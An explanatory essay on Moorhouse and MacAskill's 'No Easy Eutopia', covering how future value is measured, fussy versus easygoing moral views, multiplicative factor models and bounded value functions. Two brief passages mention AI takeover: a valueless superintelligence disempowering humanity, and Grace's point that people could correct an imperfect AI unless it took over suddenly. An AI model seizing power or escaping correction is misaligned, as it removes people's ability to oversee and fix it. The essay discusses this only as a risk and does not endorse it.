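# "No Easy Eutopia": the argument that a near-best future is a narrow target

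## What the essay asks and how it measures a future's value

*No Easy Eutopia* is a Forethought essay in moral philosophy by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. They consider how many of the futures in which humanity survives come close to the best it could achieve. They argue that on most plausible moral views very few do, and that many futures most people would call wonderful fall far short. A eutopia is a very good future, though not necessarily a perfect or unique one. They use this word because the Greek prefix *eu-* means "good" or "well", whereas Thomas More made "utopia" in 1516 from parts meaning "no place".

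Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the transition to very advanced AI could go, published "No Easy Eutopia" in August 2025. It is the second of five essays in *Better Futures*, which also includes a supplement. Moorhouse and MacAskill wrote the second and third essays together. MacAskill wrote the other three alone, and the supplement with Philip Trammell.

### Surviving and Flourishing

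Someone who wants the long-run future to go better can try to make it likelier that humanity gets through this century. Or they can try to improve the future that follows if it does. MacAskill's names for the two factors are Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Extinction in a pandemic would be such a loss, and so would a takeover by a valueless superintelligence that left people alive but powerless. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid all that, as a fraction of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is then roughly one times the other:

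expected value ≈ Surviving × Flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10% by way of illustration, and says the figures are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible. Ending all risk of near-term catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Closing the whole gap in Flourishing would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Merely lifting Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as abolishing near-term catastrophe altogether. Other guesses give very different ratios:

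| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect Surviving | Gain from perfect Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever Surviving is the higher of the two numbers, so the argument about scale only requires that we are further from the ceiling on Flourishing than on Surviving. Some estimates are available for Surviving. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, cites extinction risks of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, as well as the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for existential catastrophe of any kind this century. Only Ord's figure roughly matches "not Surviving", which includes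 more than extinction. MacAskill grants that the argument fails for a reader who thinks catastrophe is very likely.

MacAskill offers no comparable forecasts for Flourishing, so the low figure has to come from philosophical argument, which *No Easy Eutopia* provides for the series. If a near-best future followed more or less automatically once humanity survived, Flourishing might stand at 90%. With Surviving still at 80%, raising Surviving to 100% would add 18 points, while raising Flourishing to 100% would add only 8. The case for working on Flourishing would then fail, at least on scale, and anyone who cares about the long run should go back to preventing catastrophes.

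In the supplement, MacAskill and Trammell add a reason to think that worlds saved from catastrophe are worse than average. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. If we learn that a catastrophe would have struck without our efforts, the probability that the world is badly run rises from 50% to 95%, and expected Flourishing drops from 10% to 1.9%. Averting the catastrophe was therefore worth about a fifth of what it first seemed. They admit that higher risk could instead go with higher value. If a given amount of computing power can yield far more capability than anyone now knows how to extract, AI takeover is a bigger danger, but a future that escapes it could also hold far more value.

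Scale is one of three considerations in the series, along with how neglected and how tractable each problem is. MacAskill thinks the case for Flourishing is weakest on tractability.

### The voyage to the island

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to arrive if the island is large, visible and close, and if the ship's navigation works and points the right way. It may succeed even if the ship never lands, if the crew can send out smaller boats and not everyone has to get ashore.

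The size of the island stands for the range of futures that are near-best. Navigation stands for whether society as a whole comes to hold the correct moral view and acts on it. The small boats stand for the possibility that only some people hold that view, and get most of what they want by compromising with the rest. (Readers who doubt that there is a correct moral view can substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection; MacAskill says most of the arguments carry over.) *No Easy Eutopia* covers only the size of the island. The next essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), covers navigation and the boats. A reader could therefore accept every argument about the island's size and still expect humanity to reach a near-best future.

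The image has drawn criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that featured the series for a week in April 2026 (Tremlett, *Better Futures Highlight Week*, 2026). In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one reader preferred to picture society as the ship itself, drifting through better and worse stretches of sea, with the priority on improving the ship. Moorhouse agreed that the island can mislead, because life on board can go well or badly whether or not the ship arrives, and possible futures may not divide neatly into success and failure.

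### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

To show how narrow the target is, "No Easy Eutopia" measures a future's value on a scale with two fixed points. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has value 0. A best feasible future, meaning any future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, has value 1.

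The percentile needs a probability distribution, and "No Easy Eutopia" uses that of an observer who is far better informed than we are but still cannot foresee how chaotic processes will turn out. If it used the reader's own distribution, nobody could ever find out that the best feasible future was better than they had supposed. The essay also defines the best feasible future relative to one moral view at a time, so two people with different values may have quite different futures in mind.

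Two thresholds follow:

- A *eutopia*, or near-best future, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future.
- A *mostly-great future* has at least 50% of it.

Every other future gets its number from a comparison with a gamble. Take some future F, and compare having F for certain with a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. When p is tiny the guarantee is better, and when p is close to 1 the gamble usually is. Somewhere in between, the two are equally good, and that value of p is the value of F:

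v(F) = p exactly when F for certain is as good as a probability p of a best feasible future and 1 − p of extinction

The definition is consistent with the two fixed points, since the gamble's expected value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. It also gives "twice as good" a precise meaning. One future is twice as good as another when a coin toss between the better one and extinction is as good as getting the lesser one for sure. The thresholds have no special standing on this scale, so going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%, which crosses the mostly-great line.

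Readers of the authors' own summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, questioned both ends of the scale. One asked whether anything important happens in the top 0.01% of futures. A best feasible future, which has a value of 1, is not an upper limit, and on an extreme enough view most of the value could lie beyond it, which would make 1 an odd choice for the top of the scale. Another comment was that "extinction" is too loose a definition of zero, because a violent end next year is worse than nothing and a gentle end after a million pleasant years is much better. According to the reply, the definition should at least have said "near-term extinction", and only a very specific outcome would have a value of exactly zero.

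### What the scale assumes

Moorhouse and MacAskill get these numbers by applying a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to an impartial ranking of prospects as better or worse. (A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.) The theorem usually concerns one person's preferences. A moral outlook yields such numbers only if its ranking meets four conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives completeness and transitivity as the two conditions for ordering a set of options at all. Completeness requires that, of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity rules out futures so good or so bad that no probability could balance them against something ordinary. Without it, there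 might be no p at which the gamble and the guarantee are equally good. Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect in the same proportions leaves their order unchanged. A ranking that meets all four conditions can be written as a numerical scale whose zero and unit are free choices, as they are for temperature. Assigning values to extinction and the best feasible future fixes both the zero and the unit.

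Completeness is the hardest of these to accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill call it "a very substantive assumption" that needs further work. Someone might judge a future better than the gamble when p is below 0.2 and worse when p is above 0.7, but think that in between neither is better and the two are not equal. For that person, the future has no single value, and there may be no answer to whether it is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open how much of the essay's argument would still hold if many comparisons were like this.

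The scale ranks outcomes, so using it does not commit anyone to consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends only on how good its results are. A person can think that a gamble with humanity's future has the better prospects, and in that sense hope for it, and still think it wrong to impose such a risk on others.

### Common-sense utopia

Because of this scale, the essay's thesis is more surprising than the claim that perfection is hard to reach, which few people would deny. "No Easy Eutopia" argues that many futures that seem wonderful are worth less than half as much as the best feasible one. A 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction would then be better than getting one of those futures for certain.

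The essay's test case is a society called *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose from many different cultures and groups to belong to. Science advances without endangering the world, and bargaining has replaced war. Earth is an unspoilt natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings hardly suffer.

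"No Easy Eutopia" compares a guarantee of that society with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Most readers will probably choose the guarantee without much thought. The authors report that they strongly share this intuition, but they conclude that it is mistaken.

Anyone who prefers the guarantee to the 10% gamble values common-sense utopia at more than 0.1. "No Easy Eutopia" puts its value lower than that, but the essay's thesis requires only that it be below 0.5, so that common-sense utopia doesn't count as mostly great. A reader could therefore refuse the gamble, value common-sense utopia at 0.3, and still agree that it misses most of what was possible. The essay calls the opposing position "easygoing liberalism", the view that what matters is that people get to live the lives they want, so abundance and freedom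 are more or less enough. On that view, common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.5.

The guarantee may also appeal partly because people feel that nobody has the right to stake humanity on a one-in-ten chance. That feeling is a judgement about choosing, which the scale doesn't measure. It is hard to tell by introspection how much of the intuition would remain without it.

### Fussy and easygoing views

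A moral view is *easygoing* to the extent that a wide range of futures is close in value to the best feasible one, and *fussy* to the extent that only a narrow range is. A view can be easygoing because moral flaws reduce a future's value only slightly, or because value has a low enough ceiling that a civilisation using a small part of the available resources gets most of the way to it.

"No Easy Eutopia" measures the width of the target by probability. It starts with a reasonable probability distribution over the ways the future could go, limited to futures in which humanity survives and people put no more serious effort than they do today into bringing about the very best outcomes as such. A view of value is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely among these, and the essay suggests a threshold of under 1%.

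"As such" means what philosophers call *de dicto*. A person who works for the best outcome *de dicto* wants whatever is in fact best, and would change what they pursue if they learned that something else was best. Someone who works for prosperity, or for the spread of their religion, is not doing this, even if that goal turns out to be what matters most, so their efforts stay in the distribution. The definition holds constant only the deliberate search for the good, which the ship's navigation represents, so that the island can be measured separately.

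Someone with a fussy view can therefore still be optimistic, because they can think the target is narrow and expect people to aim at it and hit it. When one reader proposed a graph of how value might be spread over possible futures, the reply in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* was that the curve would require assuming that future people are not trying to optimise.

Fussiness also leads to very small numbers for very appealing futures, and these are easy to misread. In the 2026 discussion thread, Moorhouse warned that quoting a future's value as a fraction of the best has a "missing mood". A tiny fraction of the best feasible future sounds barren, or at best neutral, but our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth only that much. So might common-sense utopia, which is by stipulation wildly better than the world today. Moorhouse wrote that the joy, freedom and discovery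 in it would be entirely real and could dwarf all the good that humanity has enjoyed so far. MacAskill makes a similar comparison with Cockaigne, the land of plenty in medieval myth, where everyone stayed young and could eat as much as they liked. A medieval peasant would probably take today's rich countries for Cockaigne, though the people who live in them know they are far from perfect.

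## How a single moral error could lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in two ways that a near-best future is a narrow target. They first consider particular moral mistakes and how much value each could lose, then examine the structure of moral theories. The argument from mistakes begins with the present world.

### The catastrophes of the present

Most people since the invention of farming have lived with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid ranking by birth. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that these arrangements came from people's beliefs and were not forced by scarcity. Often even the victims did not see that these arrangements were wrong.

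They think we are living through a moral catastrophe too. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Readers who care little about animals can find a catastrophe of their own, because very different moral outlooks condemn the present world:

| Moral outlook | What it finds catastrophic today |
|---|---|
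| Most religious views | Most people follow the wrong faith or none, and spiritual values are eroding |
| Pro-life ethics | There are over 70 million abortions a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides |
| Cosmopolitan ethics | Millions of children die each year from easily preventable diseases, and immigration limits make the world less free and poorer |

The phrase "moral catastrophe" comes from the philosopher Evan Williams, but Moorhouse and MacAskill use it for any sufficiently large loss of value, whether or not many people are to blame. Someone can hold one of these outlooks without thinking that the world is getting worse or that extinction would be better.

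These outlooks contradict each other, so they can't all be right. The argument works as long as the correct one, whichever it is, implies that a world most people consider normal is gravely flawed. But Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that "a significant fraction" of the possible value is lost on each outlook, and a future has to lose more than half to fall short of mostly great. The survey therefore suggests that large, unnoticed errors are common, but it doesn't show that they are large enough to prevent a mostly great future.

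### Why abundance might not be a cure

Someone who believes in easy eutopia can accept all this and still expect the flaws to go away as the world gets richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this view with a person who has severe chronic pain but is otherwise satisfied with life, and who then hears of a fast and effective cure. That person's life is bad now, but a nearly ideal one is within easy reach. Abundance might likewise put a nearly ideal future within humanity's easy reach.

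Further technological progress would help with poverty and disease, but on many conservative and religious views it would also do more damage to traditional and spiritual ways of living. Common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, could also contain several moral errors that nobody would feel the need to correct, because they would not bother anyone in a rich, free society.

### Four errors with no safe option

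One possible error is to keep the population too small. A galaxy full of flourishing people could be worth billions of times as much as a civilisation that never leaves our solar system. Yet the people in the smaller civilisation wouldn't miss the larger one, since the extra people would not make them any better off.

Philosophers also disagree about how to weigh the number of people against how well each person lives. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value. Variable-value views combine total and average wellbeing.

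Suppose the same resources could support either 1 billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each, or 100 billion people with 10 each. On the total view, the small population has a value of 100 billion and the large one 1,000 billion, so a society that chose the small one would lose 90% of the value. On a critical-level view that subtracts 20 from each person's wellbeing, the small population has a value of 80 billion and the large one minus 1,000 billion, which is far worse than having no people at all. Short lives can also fall below the critical level, so a future full of happy digital workers, each of whom runs for one task and then stops, could have negative value on this kind of view. Every theory of population ethics is controversial. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* mentions "impossibility theorems", which prove that any such theory must violate at least one principle that seems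 obvious.

Society could also err in how it treats digital beings, who could greatly outnumber biological ones. If people own them and use them as they like, as they do with software today, these beings could be much worse off than they might have been, even if they never suffer. It may also be wrong to own a being with moral status, however much it enjoys its work. Death may be bad in itself, and a digital being may die whenever someone stops running it or changes it enough. But if digital beings have full rights, including the vote, they could soon form a large majority and end up controlling most of society, because their numbers can grow faster than the human population. If human values are distinctively important, that could lose almost everything worthwhile. Protecting digital beings' welfare but denying them the vote would still be a grave error if the inequality itself is unjust.

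Society could also act on the wrong theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think that only the quality of conscious experience makes a life go well. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and preference-satisfactionists think that what matters is getting what you want. The three rarely disagree about how to help someone today, because money, health and education improve a life according to all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this agreement is unsurprising, since philosophers built the theories to fit the same everyday cases. The theories can still diverge widely in less familiar cases.

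An advanced civilisation could design beings whose lives are good on one theory of wellbeing but not on another. It might fill the future with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, this future could lack almost everything of value. But if experience is all that matters, a future of friendship, striving and achievement could waste resources that would have supported far more bliss.

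The last of the four errors is a bad division of resources in space. Early settlers may take essentially everything that humanity will ever be able to reach, and may be able to hold it indefinitely. If whoever arrives first keeps the resources, a tiny number of people could end up with most of them. Dividing them equally among everyone alive, with little chance to trade, would give many resources to people who have no use for them, or who would waste them or do harm with them. Some environmentalists and people focused on suffering would object to settlement under any rule, and would prefer to keep most of the cosmos as a permanent nature reserve. But if a planet of flourishing people is better than barren rock, that reserve would lose most of the possible value.

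A cautious society might hedge by splitting its resources between rival answers. If value grows in proportion to resources, an even split between happiness machines and richer lives would secure about half of the achievable value whichever theory is right. But with four separate two-way disputes and an even split on each, only a sixteenth of the resources would go to a use that is right on all four. Hedging does even worse when one side thinks the other side's choice is harmful, as the critical-level view implies about the large population.

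The essay's list also includes weighing suffering wrongly against happiness, banning the most valuable goods, making lives too alike or too unequal, spending resources too early, mishandling infinite value or possible deals with distant civilisations and the makers of a simulation, and locking in values before anyone has reflected on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the list to be far from exhaustive. They also warn that a society could worry so much about moral error that it became overbearing or paranoid. They do not estimate how likely any of the errors is, and a society could have a good chance of avoiding them all even though the list is long.

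### Value as a product of factors

"No Easy Eutopia" suggests that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so a low score on one would greatly reduce the total even if the others were high. A world of happy, free clones would lack diversity, for example, and a world of varied, happy drones would lack autonomy. Moorhouse and MacAskill see something similar in individual lives. A person who has good relationships and material comfort but also has severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to those whose lives are going well in every way.

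Their toy model makes the value of the future

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N

where the N factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, so the average value of the future is 2^−N, which halves with every added factor. High scores on most factors do not help much if one is very low. The numbers 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 and a product of only 0.021.

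With five factors, "No Easy Eutopia" gives a mean value of about 0.03 and a 75th percentile of 0.034. It puts the best feasible future at the 99.9th percentile, where the value is about 0.48.

The essay does not give the share of futures in the model that are mostly great, but it is easy to work out. The shares that follow are a new calculation and do not appear in the essay. With five factors, the probability that V exceeds some value v is

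1 − v(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24), where t = −ln v

About 1.5% of futures reach half of 0.48. But the essay defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in this model, and only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that. The difference is small, but it matters because the two percentages fall on either side of the 1% threshold the essay suggests for calling a view fussy.

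The result depends much more on other assumptions. This table, also a new calculation, keeps five factors and the 99.99th percentile:

| How the factors work | Best feasible future | Share of futures at least half as good |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, multiplied | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| All move together, multiplied | almost 1 | 13% |
| Independent, multiplied, each between 0.8 and 1 | 0.92 | 95% |
| Independent, averaged instead of multiplied | 0.92 | 62% |

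The share of futures that are mostly great also depends on the number of factors. It is about 16% with two independent factors between 0 and 1, and about 4.5% with three.

If all five factors move together, mostly-great futures are about twenty times as common as in the original model, though still a minority. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume the factors are independent but do not argue for this. In the last essay of the series, MacAskill notes that perfect correlation would raise the average value of the future from 1/32 to 1/6 without improving the average of any single factor.

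We might expect some correlation between the factors, because a society that thinks carefully about digital beings will probably think carefully about population ethics too, and a dictator with terrible values could get everything wrong at once. However, the essay measures how narrow the target is on the assumption that people make no more serious effort than they do today to find and bring about whatever is best. Such an effort is the most likely reason a society would get all the factors right together, so excluding it makes independence more plausible.

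The third row of the table is a bigger problem for the argument. In the essay's model, a score below 0.2 on any factor is as likely as a score above 0.8. Someone who expects rich, free societies to do fairly well on each factor would reject that assumption, and would find that most futures are mostly great even if the factors multiply. To rule this out, Moorhouse and MacAskill would have to show that serious errors are likely, but their examples show only that such errors are possible.

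### Yudkowsky's fragile value and Grace's reply

The idea that a good future can depend on every one of several ingredients predates "No Easy Eutopia". In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill connects the narrowness of eutopia with "Value is Fragile" (2009), by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values, but without our dislike of repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might make real discoveries but have no consciousness to enjoy them. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky wrote that losing any one of sympathy, boredom and consciousness would lose most of the future's expected value, though he called any such short list "a fool's errand".

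The AI researcher Katja Grace was not convinced that a small mistake in specifying values would be so destructive. She thought the standard examples came from people trying to write values down and leaving out something huge, as someone describing a face might forget the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces learns them imperfectly, but its output usually looks very much like a face. Grace guessed that values learned this way would also contain smaller errors, and could lead to a future far better than endless repetition. She added that people could keep correcting an imperfect AI system unless it took over suddenly.

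Grace's reply is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's claim than to "No Easy Eutopia". She allowed that the result might be a wonderful utopia that still fell short of the best one people could design after thousands of years of thought. That would be a great relief to Yudkowsky, who feared a future worth almost nothing, but on Moorhouse and MacAskill's view it could still be worth less than half as much as the best future. How much less depends on what is valuable. MacAskill thinks that if variety matters in the way his own theory proposes, even a future of joyful and diverse lives could miss most of the value.

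### Why a great future seems close

A near-best future can seem only a few reforms away, even if many things have to go right to reach it. "No Easy Eutopia" compares this with the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to get used to improvements in our lives. People think that life would be almost perfect if they had some particular thing, but once they have it, they agree that life is better and still see plenty of room for improvement. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that we would adjust to a wonderful society in the same way, and could keep adjusting through one improvement after another. Looking back, we would realise that the best future had been much further away than we thought.

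"No Easy Eutopia" acknowledges that the comparison could mislead, because someone on a treadmill keeps noticing what is missing, while people in a flawed future might be entirely content. Few people today feel that society is worse for being smaller than it could be, even if the additional people would be glad to be alive. Future people might even engineer themselves and their children to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

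The treadmill also has an easygoing reading. If people find fault with any society once they are used to it, they would find fault with a near-best one too, so their dissatisfaction would be weak evidence of how much value was missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think judgements about the value of whole futures are especially prone to bias because neither experience nor theory constrains them much. They grant that this argument does not rule out a moral view on which eutopia is easy.

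## Which moral views make the target narrow

The examples of moral error don't show how much value each error would lose. That depends on how a moral view combines the contents of a future into a single value, which is the subject of Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument. They sort moral views by how the maximum value a civilisation could achieve grows with its resources, meaning the matter, energy, space and time it controls. They find that mostly-great futures are common on only one kind of view.

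Moorhouse and MacAskill quickly dismiss two kinds of view about how value grows with resources, which leaves linear and bounded views. On a superlinear view, doubling the resources more than doubles the achievable value, so someone who held it would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner. On a sublinear but unbounded view, each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before, but the total can grow without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view has most of the problems of both linear and bounded views.

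### Linear views

The total view is the standard example of a linear view. On this view, every region of space and time adds its own value, whatever exists elsewhere. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future.

A civilisation can also lose value by using its resources inefficiently. Its value, as a fraction of what the best use of all resources would produce, is the share of resources it uses multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. A civilisation that uses 80% of the resources at 60% of the best efficiency gets 48% of that value, which falls short of a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a single arrangement of matter probably produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best outcome would contain as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement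 might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

"No Easy Eutopia" considers one way that extra resources might matter less and less even to a total utilitarian. Such a person might aim to maximise the chance of creating infinite value, or to trade with distant civilisations that control far more than we do. They would try the most promising routes first, and each further route would add less. But society would still have to optimise for something very specific and unusual, so the target would stay narrow.

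### How far the best uses exceed the rest

Scale alone may not make the target narrow. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people will probably settle other star systems if humanity survives, and settlers could take almost everything within reach for ordinary reasons. Whether linear views make the target narrow therefore depends mostly on the other premise, that few likely uses of resources come close to the best.

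Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases far exceed the typical one, as happens with personal wealth and scientific citations. Their evidence comes mainly from reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy that for a few seconds of it "one could give up ten years of life, perhaps all of life". Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating, but add that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and that other kinds of mind might be capable of far better experiences.

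"No Easy Eutopia" also cites a pilot survey from *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, in which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) asked 97 adults to compare their most intense experiences of pleasure and pain with their second most intense. Over half rated the most intense at least twice as intense as the second. They call this tentative support for the idea that human pleasure and pain vary at least a hundredfold. The answers rely on memory and provide little evidence about goods other than pleasure, such as knowledge or friendship.

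MacAskill returned to the same evidence with Assadi in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), and they reached a more cautious conclusion. They examine a claim they call Extremity of the Best, which compares two groups of ways people are likely to use resources in future. The first group contains uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one. The second contains uses that have positive value but less than 90% of the efficiency at the 99.9th percentile. The claim is that the second group's average efficiency is less than a thousandth of the first's.

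"No Easy Eutopia" relies on the claim that good uses are rare, with only a small fraction of likely uses being more than half as efficient as the best. This could be true even if the thousandfold claim, which is about the size of the gap, were false. For example, if nearly every likely use were a tenth as efficient as the best, a civilisation that controlled every galaxy would still achieve only about a tenth of the possible value.

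MacAskill and Assadi find evidence on both sides of the thousandfold claim. The perceived intensity of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that pleasure may not have extreme peaks. But pleasure could lack extreme peaks within each kind of experience while some kinds are enormously better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, and either may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

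MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years presumably doubts that the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than the best human ones. MacAskill and Assadi lean towards the ten years or find the choice unclear, but they allow that we may lack the imagination to judge, and they end up agnostic. None of this counts against the best possible experience being two or ten times better, which would be enough for "No Easy Eutopia".

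Moorhouse and MacAskill's warning about possible and likely uses is more of a problem for their premise. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but people do not choose among them at random. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill support their premise partly by observing that most possible uses of resources have essentially no value, but this tells us little about what rich and free people would actually do.

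Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that anyone unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should treat it as fat-tailed, because averaging a fat-tailed distribution with a thin-tailed one leaves a fat tail. But this doesn't show how many uses are at least half as efficient as the best. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that most of the likely uses are that efficient cannot conclude from this premise alone that mostly-great futures have a probability below 1%. The premise is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

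### Bounds on the value of the universe

Linear views also imply that common-sense utopia, because it stays within one solar system, is far worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Many people find this hard to accept. A bounded view can avoid it if the upper bound on value is low, because a tiny chance of even the best future is then worth very little.

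One option is to put the bound on the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Everything humanity could ever do would then be a tiny addition to the total, and a smooth value function is almost linear over so small a range.

A simple function shows how close to straight it could be. Let x be the amount of good in the universe, counted in common-sense utopias, and let its value be

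v(x) = x / (1 + x)

This rises towards 1 without ever reaching it. Suppose that aliens already account for 10^30 units and that humanity could add up to 10^22, one for each star within reach. Adding half of that 10^22 would achieve half of the possible gain, to within about one part in a hundred million. The view is therefore in effect linear for any choice humanity faces, and just as fussy as a linear view. This result depends on the aliens, because if humanity is alone, a bound on the value of the universe is also a bound on the difference humanity makes.

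### Bounds on the difference humanity makes

A difference-making view puts the bound on the value of humanity's own contribution, however much good or bad exists elsewhere. If the bound is very high, the view is in effect linear, even across 10^22 star systems. But if common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the bound, most of the universe could go unused without much loss. Inefficiency also matters less, because a civilisation can make up for it by using more resources.

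Whether such a view is easygoing depends on how it handles bads, such as lives of suffering. Separate aggregation applies the bounded function to goods and bads separately, then adds the results. Joint aggregation first subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies the function to the difference.

Moorhouse and MacAskill do not commit to a particular function. The values below use x/(1+x) for goods and −x/(1+x) for bads. One common-sense utopia counts as one unit of good, and a bad star system contains exactly enough suffering to cancel it.

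| Future | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10^22 star systems, all good | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 10^22 star systems, one bad | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 10^22 star systems, ten bad | 0.09 | almost 1 |
| 10^22 star systems, 40% bad | about 0 | almost 1 |

With separate aggregation, one bad star system among 10^22 halves the value of an otherwise perfect civilisation, which therefore just misses being mostly great. The same fraction of the world's roughly $400 trillion in wealth is four millionths of a cent. If bads add up without limit, a single bad system brings the value down to 0, the same as extinction. That system would contain an enormous amount of suffering, so it is not trivial. But a civilisation spread over so many stars would have to prevent anything like it everywhere, and probably wouldn't manage that without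 trying very hard.

With joint aggregation, the one bad system makes almost no difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill classify only this kind of view as easygoing, and even here the goods have to outweigh the bads. If 60% of the star systems were bad, the value would be close to −1.

### What the easygoing view costs

Joint aggregation leads to what Moorhouse and MacAskill call *scale tipping*. A future could contain a million galaxies of suffering and exactly enough galaxies of flourishing to cancel it. Its value would be 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the value to 0.5, and adding nine would raise it to 0.9, which would make the future a eutopia. It is hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much amid so much suffering.

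Difference-making views with a bound also violate stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. A dominated prospect should never come out better. Suppose that the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain nothing or the equivalent of two common-sense utopias, and that humanity has two options:

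- Option A adds one unit in either case, so the universe ends up with 1 or 3.
- Option B adds four units if the rest is empty and nothing otherwise, so the universe ends up with 4 or 2.

B dominates A, since B gives an even chance of a total value of 2 or 4, while A gives an even chance of 1 or 3. But if we apply x/(1+x) to humanity's contribution alone, A is worth 0.5. B has an even chance of adding four units, which are worth 0.8, or nothing, so it is worth only 0.4. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that this conflict arises generally when someone combines caring about the difference they make themselves with risk aversion, of which an upper bound on value is one form.

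A further problem arises if badness has no limit. The worst feasible future could then be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good, because a common-sense utopia around one star is already close to the upper bound on goodness. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a chance greater than one in 10^22 of that worst future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. This reason to prefer extinction could disappear if aliens would settle our part of the universe in humanity's absence and would be more likely to fill it with suffering.

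Putting a lower bound on badness removes the lean towards extinction but encourages reckless gambles. If x/(1+x) measures the value of good outcomes and its mirror image measures the value of bad ones, a world with a thousand units of net suffering would have a lower value than the expected value of a coin toss between cancelling all of that suffering and multiplying it a trillion times.

Only scale tipping is specific to joint aggregation. Separate aggregation also violates stochastic dominance when it values only the difference humanity makes, and it has the same trouble with very bad futures. Linear views avoid these problems but rank tiny chances of vast futures above a guaranteed wonderful one. Anyone who rejects the easygoing view must therefore judge that its problems are worse than those of its rivals, and someone who is very confident that common-sense utopia is mostly great could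 reasonably judge otherwise.

### Average welfare and population size

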